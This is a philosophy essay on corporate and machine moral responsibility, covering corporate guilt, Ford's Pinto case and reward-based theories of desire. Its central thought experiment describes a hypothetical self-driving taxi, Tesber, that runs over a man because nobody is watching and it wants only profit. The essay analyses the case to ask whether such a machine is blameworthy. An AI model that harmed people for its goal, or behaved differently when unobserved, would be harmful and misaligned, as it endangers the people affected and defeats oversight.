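In 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone, and the executive Gregory Lee signed a newspaper advertisement with the words "we are truly sorry". Altner points out that Lee's own sorrow would mean little unless it affected what Samsung did. But it is hard to believe that Samsung was sorry in any other sense.

Thompson turns this doubt into an argument in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents* (2018). On Thompson's view, the aim of blame is to make wrongdoers feel guilty, and so bring their understanding of the wrong into line with the victim's. List and Pettit's groups have beliefs and preferences, which are attitudes to propositions, such as *that we have broken a rule*. But moral emotions are directed at agents. Guilt is directed at oneself, and resentment at the person who wronged one. A group that can only have attitudes to propositions therefore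 can't feel guilt or care about anyone, so we can only manage it, as we would anything towards which we take Strawson's objective attitude. Thompson doesn't just assert that companies lack consciousness, which would beg the question against functionalists.

Björnsson and Hess had already argued that companies can have states that play the same moral role as guilt. Suppose a competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board adopts the position that Acme is responsible. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes and begins an expensive clean-up. Some employees become more careful without consciously deciding to, and their colleagues encourage this, until care becomes normal at Acme. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation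 was false.

An obvious objection is that Acme is only protecting its reputation. Björnsson and Hess reply that it might apologise and compensate people because its policy is to do so when it has caused harm, even when that is bad for the company. Acme may have adopted the policy for the sake of its image, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and we don't usually think that makes guilt insincere. They accept that many companies lack such mechanisms, or have them only to some degree, but suggest that anger at such a company may still be worthwhile because it can push the company to develop them.

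Another objection is that guilt has to hurt. Björnsson and Hess deny that this is strictly necessary for moral agency. They add that when a company really tries to change its values, the new values conflict with its old habits and commitments, which is disruptive and unwelcome much as pain is. The comparison seems strained, since a company can be in turmoil without anyone suffering, and many people who want a wrongdoer to feel guilty want the wrongdoer to suffer. Their more general argument is stronger. Guilt focuses attention on what matters morally and motivates people to put things right. If policies, training and promotions can do both for a company, a sceptic needs to explain what the feeling would add.

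They also acknowledge that their conclusion is conditional. If companies can have beliefs and desires of their own, they can have equivalents of guilt. A reader who finds corporate guilt absurd can treat that absurdity as a reason to deny that companies have beliefs and desires.

Thompson would say that people who blame a wrongdoer aren't satisfied if he only acts as if he felt guilty. Piovarchy answers that many people do stop blaming a company once it has apologised, repaired the damage and shown that it won't do the same again. He also argues that blameworthiness depends on the attitude a wrongdoer acted on, and that whether he can feel guilty afterwards doesn't settle what that attitude was. Someone who felt terrible while he was robbing you would still be to blame. Piovarchy prefers to think of blame as protest, which can have a point even if the wrongdoer never hears it.

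This reply works well against the claim that an agent incapable of guilt can't show a bad will, but less well, on a care-based account, against the claim that companies can't care about people. A functionalist could answer the second claim by questioning Thompson's account of what attitudes are about. If a claims department follows what happens to Richard Grimshaw over the years and adjusts its help to his needs, the company seems to have some attitude towards *him*, not just towards a proposition that mentions him.

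### A company that can't consider the harm

Piovarchy also thinks that conditions like List and Pettit's excuse too many companies. He imagines a company whose founders wrote its constitution so that it can't treat harm to the environment as a reason to forgo profit. It clears forest in the Amazon, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. Since its structure prevents it from making the relevant judgments or acting on them, List and Pettit's conditions seem to excuse it. But villagers who understood this would probably not blame the company any less, and they might say they objected precisely to its inability to consider the harm.

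Wonka Co. poisons a river without knowing or having reason to suspect that its waste is toxic. Piovarchy thinks this company expresses no view about whether poisoning people matters. By contrast, the company in the Amazon knows what its pollution does to the villagers and carries on, so he attributes to it the attitude that the harm is no reason to stop. This applies Talbert's argument about the psychopath who robs a shop to a corporation.

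A company that excludes a consideration may not thereby judge it unimportant. A judge who must disregard illegally obtained evidence can still think it relevant to whether the defendant is guilty. But the judge has a reason for excluding the evidence that the defendant could accept, such as discouraging the police from breaking the law. The company can offer the villagers no such reason. Someone who thinks responsibility requires control will find this less convincing, and may prefer to blame the founders. Piovarchy agrees that the founders may be to blame, but he doesn't think this excuses the company.

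Many philosophers would excuse a person whose values brainwashers had replaced overnight. In *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, Collins and de Haan (2023) argue that existing versions of this view would excuse too many organisations, since outsiders design and alter real organisations all the time. In one of their cases, an organisation that has put workers' safety first for years goes into involuntary administration through no fault of its own. They propose to revise the view so that organisations can still be responsible for acting on procedures or aims that others imposed on them.

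Ford differs from the company in the Amazon because nothing in its constitution prevented it from taking safety into account. Every carmaker has to stop spending money on safety at some point, so comparing a danger with a cost isn't enough to show a bad will. On a judgment-based account, the objection to Ford is that it gave people's lives too little weight, since it knew that a small sum per car would have saved some people from burning to death.

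### What Ford wanted

Philosophers of group agency rarely discuss the desire-based account, so we have to work out for ourselves how it applies to companies. If a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, Ford had plenty of desires. According to the court in the Grimshaw case, it wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and sold for no more than $2,000. It is harder to tell what Ford wanted as an end in itself. It presumably wanted its cars not to catch fire, but perhaps only because fires lead to recalls and lawsuits. If so, it resembled Kant's profit-minded grocer and had no good will even when it made safe cars.

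Good will also requires the right concepts. A procedure that aims only to reduce the total cost of burns, at $67,000 each, aims to reduce an expense. But Ford can't claim that it didn't know what the figure stood for, because its analysts understood the deaths and burns they wrote about. This makes Ford a better candidate for blameworthy indifference than a creature as simple as Psychlops. If the lack of a desire to spare people helps explain why Ford left the tank as it was, the desire-based account implies that Ford was blameworthy.

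Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory of desire makes this verdict much less secure. On their view, an agent desires something intrinsically only if it has a learning system that treats representations of that thing as rewards. Ford's managers have such systems in their brains, and bonuses affect those systems, but the resulting desires belong to the managers, not to Ford. A company as a whole learns only in a looser sense, for example by giving bigger budgets to the divisions that make money and copying what they do. If this counts as learning from reward, profit is the thing a company is most likely to desire intrinsically. It would desire safety intrinsically only if it also rewarded safety directly, for example by expanding the factories with the fewest injuries regardless of what they earned. If it doesn't count, companies have no intrinsic desires, and their lack of good will is no more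 objectionable than that of a tsunami, which also has no desires.

On Shoemaker's version of the care-based account, a company can't care about anyone unless something else can play the role of emotion. Björnsson and Hess think something can. They suggest that caring, in the sense that matters for responsibility, means recognising what is morally important, responding to it for non-strategic reasons, and re-examining one's priorities after failing to respond well. A company could do all this, and could also have the lasting commitments and evaluative judgments that Sripada includes in caring, though not the feelings.

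Feeling seems to matter more for some kinds of will than for others. The man in a hurry who treads on your foot needn't feel anything about you, and that is part of what is wrong with his attitude. So we can fairly easily accept that a company without feelings can be indifferent. It is harder to accept that it can be kind or malicious, because we normally expect a kind person to be glad when things go well for others and a malicious person to enjoy hurting them. A functionalist can say that these feelings are only the usual human signs of wanting someone to do well or badly. A company that kept paying for a burned child's treatment, when no one would have noticed if it had stopped, would be a good test of whether wanting the child to do well is enough for kindness without the feelings.

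### From companies to machines

Björnsson and Hess end by asking when machines that take in information, make decisions and learn will become moral agents. List takes up this question in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) and notes that companies and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents that can affect the social world. If we can hold a company responsible without first showing that it is conscious, it would be arbitrary to require a machine to be conscious. List tentatively concludes that an AI system could be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He thinks consciousness matters more to whether we owe such a system the stronger kind of moral concern than to whether it can be responsible.

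The analogy is weakest where a company relies on its members. Acme may feel nothing, but it can hire people who understand guilt and are good at noticing when someone is about to get hurt. If Grimshaw's family writes an angry letter to Ford, a person with a conscience opens it. Björnsson and Hess insist that a company's attitudes can differ from its members', but they agree that corporate guilt is likely to go deeper when the members share it. The example of companies therefore supports the claim that an agent can have a will without feelings *of its own*, but it doesn't show that moral understanding could exist where nobody feels anything, as in a machine without consciousness.

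A defender of artificial moral agency has to argue separately that moral agency doesn't require phenomenal consciousness, the kind that involves there being something it is like to be the agent. Semler (2025) does so in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, taking a functionalist approach. Semler starts with an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets on with people but whose inner workings are unknown, and asks whether it would matter to the creature's moral agency if we found that its brain was made of gummy worms. The thesis also distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for them, so a machine might be capable of acting wrongly but not of being responsible for it. Even a fully responsible machine couldn't play some of the roles that people play in the moral community if it weren't conscious.

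Semler doesn't think that the AI systems that existed when the thesis was written met either standard. He argues that language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning lacked mental states, so they couldn't act intentionally, and that they responded very little to moral reasons. On this view, such a machine has no good or ill will because it lacks beliefs and desires, and giving it feelings would not be the only way to change that.

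## A self-driving taxi that runs a man over: the desire-based argument for blaming a machine

Semler's verdict on machines depends on the claim that existing machines have no beliefs or desires. Altehenger and colleagues think that some machines do have desires, and that this is enough to make a machine blameworthy even if it feels nothing and makes no moral judgments. Their argument is about what they call realistic AI systems, such as self-driving cars and healthcare robots, which already exist or very probably will soon, rather than the humanlike androids of science fiction.

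They start by comparing two taxi drivers. Travis drives an SUV and cares only about making as much money as possible. He has learned that obeying the traffic rules usually earns him more, but that breaking them is quicker when nobody is watching. One night, driving down a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't get round the man, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. It is dark, his passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody will ever find out, so he runs the man over.

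Tesber is a self-driving SUV taxi whose main goal on the road is also to maximise profit, and it has learned the same lesson about traffic rules. It regularly monitors its passengers and surroundings, so it registers the darkness, the conversation and the man in the lane. It infers that running him over is the most efficient way to achieve its goal, and does so.

Altehenger and colleagues assume that Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations. Tesber seems to be indifferent to them too, so anyone who blames Travis but excuses Tesber has to find a relevant difference between them. One suggestion, for which they cite Daniel Tigard, is that only Travis is *literally* indifferent, and that machines are said not to care only as a metaphor. They mainly argue that this suggestion is wrong.

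They claim only that Tesber is blameworthy in the attributability sense. It is fitting to think the taxi ruthless and to disapprove of what it did, but it doesn't follow that anyone should punish it or that it owes anyone an explanation. They also call Travis "selfish", but that word suits Tesber less well, since the profits presumably go to its owner. Two of them, Altehenger and Menges, argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024) that such blame can be worthwhile. They allow that Tesber's designers or users may be to blame too.

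### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Tesber has at least one intrinsic desire, to maximise profit.
2. Tesber has no intrinsic desire for the right or good, and in particular none to avoid killing people.
3. The absence of a desire to avoid killing people explains why Tesber ran the man over.
4. If the absence of an intrinsic desire for the right or good explains what an agent does, the agent is blameworthy for doing it.
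5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running the man over.

The fourth step slightly simplifies Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blame. In the full account, the absence has to explain the act by rationalizing it. Altehenger and colleagues see no difficulty here, because Arpaly and Schroeder think that an action is rationalized, roughly, by the fact that it can be expected to best satisfy the agent's intrinsic desires. Running the man over makes the most sense for an agent that wants only profit.

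The second step follows from how the story describes Tesber. If the true moral theory were that we should always maximise happiness, complete good will would be an intrinsic desire to do so, which Tesber lacks. Tesber would also lack complete good will on any other plausible theory, because no plausible theory requires only that we maximise profit. Partial good will might consist of wanting to relieve suffering, tell the truth or avoid killing, and Tesber wants none of these for its own sake. A taxi that spared people only to avoid fines would also lack good will, for the same reason as Kant's grocer.

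The first step matters because a landslide also lacks any desire to avoid killing people, yet nobody thinks it ruthless, presumably because it has no desires at all.

Altehenger and colleagues set aside the rival accounts of the will to avoid claiming that Tesber has emotions or makes normative judgments. This is clearly sensible for Shoemaker's account. If caring is a disposition to have emotions, a taxi without emotions cares about neither the man nor profit, and it's hard to see how indifference to everything could reflect badly on it. But they may be too cautious about judgment-based accounts, which could support their conclusion. Tesber seems to treat the delay as a reason to keep going and the man's life as no reason to stop. If that is enough for making the relevant judgment, Talbert's argument about the psychopath who robs a shop also applies to the taxi. It doesn't apply if, as Angela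 Smith thinks, one must also be able to ask the agent for a justification.

### Does the taxi want anything?

Altehenger and colleagues defend the first step by going through four theories of desire. They point out that the step is less ambitious than it sounds. If desires are mental states, Tesber has a mind in a minimal sense, but it needn't have consciousness, emotions, language or a rich set of beliefs.

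On the **dispositional theory**, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. The desire is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on a more basic one. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit, and this tendency doesn't depend on any other. Unlike people's beliefs, Tesber's representations don't affect speech. But if that meant they weren't beliefs, most animals, babies and people with severe aphasia (a loss of language caused by brain damage) would have no beliefs or desires either. Altehenger and colleagues think that any standard loose enough to include them will also include Tesber or a machine much like it.

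This last claim is somewhat hasty. A dog can use what it knows about the kitchen to find food, hide from the vacuum cleaner or wait for its owner. One might require that a belief be usable for many different purposes like this. Dogs and babies would meet that requirement, but a machine with only one purpose might not. A more versatile machine could, so the requirement wouldn't exclude machines in general.

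The **teleofunctional theory** identifies desires with states that have the function of causing certain behaviour, much as hearts have the function of pumping blood. Animals get such functions from evolution or learning. Tesber didn't evolve, but most defenders of the theory accept that deliberate design can also give states functions. Altehenger and colleagues argue that they should accept this, because otherwise an android that processed information exactly as we do, and had all the same dispositions to behave, would lack desires merely because somebody had built it.

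*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that the apparent intentionality of language models (the way their states seem to be about things) is derived rather than intrinsic. This is a reason to be wary of functions that come from design, and the same might be said of Tesber if one of its states is aimed at profit only because an engineer meant it to be. The objection is weaker if the state got its function through the taxi's own learning. In any case, the paper is about a more demanding kind of responsibility, which requires an agent to make commitments and attribute its actions to itself.

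On Arpaly and Schroeder's own **reward theory**, an agent intrinsically desires whatever its learning system treats as a reward. Altehenger and colleagues mention virtual agents in computer games that become more likely to repeat actions that earned them good feedback from a human player. Such an agent would intrinsically desire good feedback. If Tesber learns in a similar way, with profit as the reward, it intrinsically desires profit.

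The **phenomenological theory** is the least favourable to machines. It identifies desires with dispositions to have certain feelings, such as pleasure when you come to believe you have got what you wanted. Most people would say that a taxi has no such feelings. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so we can't rule out that a realistic machine has them. They are right, but this shows only that the first step *might* be true on this theory. Carissa Véliz holds that algorithms have no desires or quality of will because they aren't sentient. Altehenger and colleagues reject her view, but say they lack the space to discuss it in detail.

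So three of the four theories support the first step and the fourth leaves it open. This is weaker support than it seems, because all three are forms of functionalism, which holds that a state is a desire because of what it does. Someone who thinks that wanting something essentially involves feeling would reject all three for the same reason.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) offers some independent support. Following Daniel Dennett, List proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, one that acts on something like beliefs and desires. He thinks it would be unfair to dismiss machines because their parts are mindless, since our own cells are mindless too. Tesber seems to qualify easily as an intentional agent on this approach, because knowing whether anyone was watching and how much time it would lose would help you predict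 whether it would stop at a red light.

List goes on to argue that an agent has free will if it also has alternatives to choose from and its intentional states make a difference to what it does. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that this confuses functional autonomy with the kind of free will that responsibility requires. Even if the objection is correct, it has little effect on Altehenger and colleagues' argument, because they don't claim that Tesber has free will and don't think that attributability requires control over where one's will comes from.

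In a more direct challenge, Semler denies in the thesis that existing systems have mental states, both on views that require inner representations and even on interpretivist views, which tie having a mind to being well explained as having one. Semler allows, however, that AI systems could in principle be moral agents. If Semler is right, Tesber could still be blameworthy, but Altehenger and colleagues would be wrong to say that some current systems are.

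### Explaining an act by a missing desire

Every agent lacks countless desires, and most of them have nothing to do with what it does. Suppose that a faulty camera had prevented Tesber from detecting the man. Tesber would still have lacked a desire to avoid killing people, but a taxi that had the desire would have hit him too. The missing desire wouldn't explain his death, and the fault would be an excuse. In the original story, Tesber detects the man and would have stopped if it had wanted to avoid killing people. (More exactly, it would have stopped if it had wanted this strongly enough, since a weak desire might have lost out to profit.)

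This still isn't enough, as Arpaly and Schroeder show with an example. Suppose the crops have failed. They would have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but it would be silly to say they failed *because* the aliens didn't do so. It makes sense to say they failed because the rains didn't come. Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference by saying that an absent cause must be one that would make a difference in nearby possible worlds, which are roughly ways things could easily have gone. The rains could easily have come, but aliens couldn't easily have brought eternal life.

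Arpaly and Schroeder don't offer this as a complete theory of explanation, and Altehenger and colleagues treat it only as a necessary condition. They compare it with James Woodward's view that failing to give someone a drug causes her death only if it was a "serious possibility" that she would receive it and survive. A doctor who forgets his patient's antibiotics may meet this condition, but a stranger on another continent who has never heard of her doesn't.

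Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber meets the condition. If its design was flexible enough, its programmers could easily have given it an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned the desire in the right environment. With that desire, it very probably would have stopped or turned back, so the lack of the desire helps explain why it ran the man over.

Altehenger and colleagues think that dogs and toddlers differ from the taxi because biology prevents them from acquiring a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. If a dog mauls someone, there is no nearby world in which the dog has that desire and leaves her alone. Its lack of the desire is then like the aliens' failure to come, so the dog isn't blameworthy. The taxi is a better candidate for blame because engineers can give it almost any goal.

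### Would it still be Tesber?

This works only if the taxi that stops in the nearby possible world is Tesber itself. Altehenger and colleagues write that a programmer might easily have "changed it into a system with such a desire", but they don't discuss whether that system would be the same agent.

The answer depends partly on what Tesber is. If Tesber is the vehicle, it can survive a software update, just as a car can survive a new engine. But the vehicle doesn't seem to be what wants the profit, since you could put an entirely different program in it. If Tesber is the system of goals, maps and learned habits that controls the vehicle, replacing its desire for profit is a much bigger change than fitting a new engine, because profit is the only thing the system wants for its own sake. Travis, by contrast, could start caring about other people and still have his memories, his friends and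 his taste in music.

It would be risky to reply that we need only a nearby world in which something with the right desire is driving, even if it isn't the same driver. Suppose that a toddler hits a baby with a toy truck. His ten-year-old sister could easily have been playing there instead, and then the baby would have been fine. If a different agent can stand in for the toddler, his lack of concern explains the injury after all, and the condition no longer excludes him.

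A better reply is that changing a single goal leaves a lot of Tesber intact. It would still know the same streets, drive in the same style and remember the same trips. When a religious conversion changes what someone wants most, we don't usually doubt that they are the same person. This reply seems right for a system that has much more to it than its goal. It is less convincing for a simple machine that consists of little more than a goal and a way of pursuing it, so the condition may exclude the simplest machines.

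Learning doesn't by itself avoid the problem, even though a gradual change is easier to survive than a sudden one. On the reward theory, whether Tesber could have learned to care also depends on its design. If its learning system treats only profit as a reward, experience can teach it that killing people is bad for business. It would then avoid killing people as a means to profit, which isn't good will. To want to spare people as an end in itself, Tesber would need a learning system in which sparing them could become a reward. People seem to have learning systems that can take on new rewards, but a taxi would have one only if its engineers had built it that way.

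### A psychopath who could never have cared

Altehenger and colleagues consider the worry that Travis is a psychopath and so can't be blameworthy. They answer that several philosophers, including Talbert, Watson and Shoemaker, think psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But it isn't clear that psychopaths can be blameworthy in this sense under Altehenger and colleagues' own test.

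The idealised psychopath breaks a cashier's arm because she is slow to open the till. If he was born unable to care about other people's pain, and no treatment or upbringing would have helped, there seems to be no nearby world in which he intrinsically desires that the cashier be spared. His lack of this desire then wouldn't explain what he did. He has no ill will either, since he only wanted money for beer. The account would therefore have to excuse him, while blaming a taxi that is no more indifferent than he is, on the grounds that an engineer could easily have improved it.

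This result is hard to accept because it would make someone less blameworthy the more hopeless his indifference was. It also fits badly with desire-based theorists' view that it doesn't matter whether an agent could have got rid of a bad desire. Altehenger and colleagues themselves insist that a ruthless act is ruthless wherever the ruthlessness came from. The test doesn't strictly contradict these claims, since it concerns what explains an act, not what the agent could control. But in practice it excuses some agents because they could not easily have been better.

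The psychopath's case is arguably closer to the drought than to the aliens. Most adults care at least a little about other people's pain, and a small difference in his genes or early development might have made him one of them. No small difference would give a dog the desire to avoid killing people. On this reading, a world is nearby if it is normal for agents of that kind, so under the test the psychopath is blameworthy and the dog and the toddler are not. But it is then doubtful that Tesber is blameworthy, because if every taxi in the fleet wants only profit, its indifference is normal for its kind.

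List's condition that agents have alternatives to choose from suggests a different approach. When asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, Martin Luther supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other." List thinks Luther *could* have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. Similarly, the psychopath could have left the cashier alone, even if nothing he cared about would have led him to. We could then blame him without supposing that he might easily have been kinder. However, List thinks free will is part of the kind of agency found in people and other complex animals, so this approach may not excuse the dog.

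It may be better to return to the idea that a lack of good will counts against an agent only if the agent has the concepts that good will requires. On this view, the psychopath is still blameworthy, but the dog is not, because it presumably has no concept of killing a person. How easily either could have changed doesn't matter.

The verdict on Tesber then depends on how it represents the man, which the story leaves vague. Tesber detects "a man", but a real taxi might classify something as a pedestrian only to predict where it will move. Travis knows that he is about to kill someone. If Tesber represents the man only as a soft object that won't damage the car, it is more like Psychlops, the simple creature that eats people without understanding that they have interests, and it is hard to call it ruthless. If Tesber has a model of the world on which people can be hurt and die, and uses that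 model to work out that this man won't live to report it, the comparison with Travis is much better. The two stories seem so similar partly because they use nearly the same words for what Travis realises and what Tesber registers.

Good will raises fewer of these problems because it involves the presence of a desire. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a healthcare robot that has an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering and acts on it. They think this robot would show partial good will and could deserve praise. We would still have to know whether it wanted to relieve *suffering* or only to produce calmer voices and lower heart rates, but we wouldn't have to ask what it might have wanted if things had been slightly different. Someone who rejected the third step of the argument about Tesber could therefore still accept that machines can be kind.

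### Too many agents, and too strange a conclusion

Some philosophers will object that the desire-based account makes far too many agents blameworthy. Small children, dogs, pigs and rattlesnakes all seem to have intrinsic desires, and most seem to lack any desire for the right or good. Altehenger and colleagues reply that their test excludes these agents because they don't have the missing desire in any nearby possible world.

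This reply works well for rattlesnakes but less well for children, because partial good will doesn't require a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. A toddler who bites his sister may lack any desire that she not be hurt. But if Nailer is right that children can have desires about other people's mental states from around 18 months, a toddler of that age could easily have had that desire. The same is true of chimpanzees, if they can represent what others feel.

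Altehenger and colleagues also reply that it wouldn't be so bad if some children and animals did turn out to be blameworthy. In the attributability sense, this would mean only that their conduct reflected a lack of good will, and it wouldn't justify punishing them. Delon was inclined to accept a similar view of animals. But Smith and Talbert can't give this reply, because they recognise only one kind of responsibility. Altehenger and colleagues admit that combining that position with the desire-based account would have implausible results, which they avoid by assuming that there are several kinds of responsibility.

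Other philosophers will find it so absurd to blame a taxi that they would rather reject any theory that implies we should. Altehenger and colleagues point out that this would be an interesting result too, since it would mean that either a prominent account of responsibility or some very influential theories of desire had failed because of what they imply about machines. That is fair, but a critic can avoid blaming the taxi without rejecting either, by denying that Tesber's lack of a desire explains its conduct in the way that blame requires.

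They also think their conclusion is less strange than it sounds, because it implies only that it can be fitting to judge Tesber negatively and disapprove of what it did. But a claim this modest may begin to look like the metaphor they wanted to avoid, since people call winters merciless without thinking that winters are blameworthy. The difference is that Tesber's behaviour depends on what it represents and what it is trying to achieve, and it would have stopped for the man if there had been a witness and a large enough fine. So if the first step of the argument is right, the word "ruthless" describes something in Tesber.

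Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that AI systems can be accountable, which is a stronger kind of responsibility, if they are committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. These norms might be ethical, rational or conventional. As far as we know, Tesber has no commitment to the norm against killing people. On Fleig-Goldstein's view, this would count against holding it accountable for the man's death, whereas on the desire-based account a similar lack makes it blameworthy. The two views are compatible because they concern different senses of responsibility. Together they imply that a taxi with no moral commitments could be ruthless but exempt from resentment, much as Watson thinks psychopaths are cruel but not accountable.

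Part of the resistance may come from the worry, raised by Wasserziehr in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for the companies behind it to avoid responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say after an accident, but it doesn't show that Tesber isn't ruthless. The argument about Tesber also doesn't help the taxi's makers, because it relies on the claim that they could easily have given the taxi a desire to avoid killing people, which the man's family would want to prove in court.

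## An agent trained by reward: whether it has desires, and whether its design excuses it

The case against Tesber, the profit-seeking taxi, assumed that a machine trained by reward can want something, and that the engineers' choice of what it wants doesn't make it any less ruthless. Whether these assumptions are true depends on how learning from reward works, which is easiest to see in an animal.

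### How a reward teaches

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns, through trial and error, which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that a rule, called the reward function, assigns to states or actions. The agent is trained to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than earlier ones. To do this, it estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from then on.

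Suppose that a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese, an example that de Font-Reaulx (2026) uses in the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*. At first the sound means nothing to the mouse, so its value is 0. The cheese brings a reward of 1. The mouse learns from its prediction error, the difference between what it expected and what it found:

prediction error = reward + (discount × value of the next situation) − value of the current situation

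If no further reward follows the cheese, the value of the next situation is 0, and the first error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The mouse then changes its estimate by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the sound rises from 0 to 0.1. The second time, the error is 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the value rises to 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.19. Each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the value and 1, so after 22 repetitions the value is just over 0.9 and the cheese hardly surprises the mouse. If the cheese then doesn't come, the error is about −0.9 and the value falls.

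The discount matters when the reward is further away. Suppose that after the second piece of cheese, a light starts to come on before the sound. The light brings no reward, but it leads to the sound, which now has a value of 0.19. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 0.19) − 0 = 0.171, so the light gains a value of about 0.017. Value spreads back in this way from the cheese to whatever predicts it, which may be how a $20 bill comes to seem worth having. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that the activity of dopamine neurons in the brain closely matches this kind of prediction error.

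In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes a program that plays CartPole, a game in which a pole is hinged upright to a cart that the program can only move forwards or backwards. One part of the program, the critic, predicts how much reward each move will bring and corrects its predictions against the results. Another part, the actor, chooses moves, favouring those with higher predicted reward. With enough practice, the program keeps the pole up whichever way it tips.

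Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that a goal can be expressed as maximising a reward only if its underlying preferences satisfy five axioms. Researchers often assume that any goal can be expressed this way. One of the axioms requires the agent to be able to compare every pair of outcomes. If justice and happiness can't be compared on a single scale, no reward function will capture the goals of someone who cares about both. A designer then couldn't specify complete good will as a reward, but could still reward part of it, such as relieving suffering.

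### Desire as a state of the reward system

When people want something, they usually pursue it, feel pleased when they get it, and learn from getting it. In his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*, Timothy Schroeder argued that the last of these is what desire is, and that the other two are its usual effects. He and Nomy Arpaly rely on this reward theory of desire in their account of good will.

In an example from Altehenger and colleagues, Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing a smile, at least when it is slightly unexpected, makes Louis's brain more likely to release a positive learning signal. This signal strengthens the connection between seeing her step and making his, so he is more likely to respond the same way next time. On the reward theory, an agent intrinsically desires something if it has a learning system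 in which representing that thing makes a positive learning signal more likely. So on this theory, Louis wants people to smile at him for its own sake.

Defenders of the theory give examples of desire without any tendency to act. Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, who hope for sunshine and dread storms but can't move at all. They seem to want sunshine without being disposed to do anything about it. Tan points out that some mathematicians want it to be true that P = NP (roughly, that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), but it would be silly to try to make it true. People can also have a tendency to act without a desire. Someone who always leaves the fridge open when he is hungry may do so only out of habit, and be annoyed when the milk goes off.

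The argument against identifying desire with pleasure relies partly on experiments. In 1991, Lamb and colleagues let hospitalised heroin addicts earn injections by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. The addicts did this for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. Other researchers made rats eat by stimulating part of the brain, and the rats showed none of the usual signs of enjoying their food. Pleasure can also occur without desire. Someone drunk enough to laugh when she smashes a family heirloom needn't have wanted to break it.

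Dopamine seems to connect the three aspects of desire. In 2001, Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated the midbrain area that releases dopamine. The rats' hearing areas reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors. The same system sends signals to areas that control action and pleasure. In severe Parkinson's disease, the cells that supply the action areas with dopamine die, and patients can lose the ability to move voluntarily, even if they firmly believe they ought to get up.

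Tan infers that the learning signal is the essence of desire, just as being H₂O is the essence of water, because in each case it explains the other properties. But this comparison makes it harder to argue that machines have desires. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a liquid with a different chemical composition wouldn't be water even if it looked and tasted the same. If so, a program without dopamine might have something that only resembles desire. Tan answers that the same kind of learning signal can occur in very different materials. That may be right, but then the argument depends on what the signal does, and the neuroscience shows only how it works in animals.

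Another problem is that the examples against each rival theory rely on the other theory's view of desire. We think the Weather Watchers want sunshine because of how they feel about it, and that the addicts wanted morphine because of how hard they worked for it. If we add that sunshine delights the Weather Watchers but never teaches them anything, they still seem to want it. The reward theory would have to deny that they do, just as the action-based theory did.

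The role of dopamine is also open to more than one interpretation. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge thinks that it makes things attractive to an animal, whether or not the animal enjoys them. If this role is more basic than its role in learning, the evidence may support a theory on which desire consists of motivation and learning is one of its effects.

The theory also gives an odd result if an engineer trains a program, switches off its learning and leaves it running. The program may pursue the same outcomes as skilfully as before, but it no longer has a working reward system, so it would seem to have lost its desires. This matters for language models, which people mostly use after training has finished. A learning signal may therefore be good evidence that an animal wants something without being the desire itself.

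### What the program represents

Even if the reward theory is correct, a learning signal gives an agent a desire only if the signal responds to a representation of the thing the agent wants. In many programs, something outside the learner computes the reward. In CartPole, for example, separate code can check the pole and send the learner a number, and the learner could receive this number without representing the pole.

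Tan uses a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea to argue that such a program does represent things as rewards. On this theory, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to produce some result reliably. The reliability must also have the right sort of explanation, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. A program that always moved the cart to the right would balance only a pole that couldn't tip to the left. The trained program can balance a pole that tips either way because it uses information about the pole's angle, which it learned to do from feedback.

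This is a good reason to think that the program represents *something*. But Tan's main example is the prediction error, which carries information about the difference between the program's expected and actual reward. An agent that represented only this difference would at most want a high score. The program also represents the angle of the pole, since it uses the angle to choose its moves. But the reward theory requires this representation to trigger the learning signal, and here the outside code triggers it.

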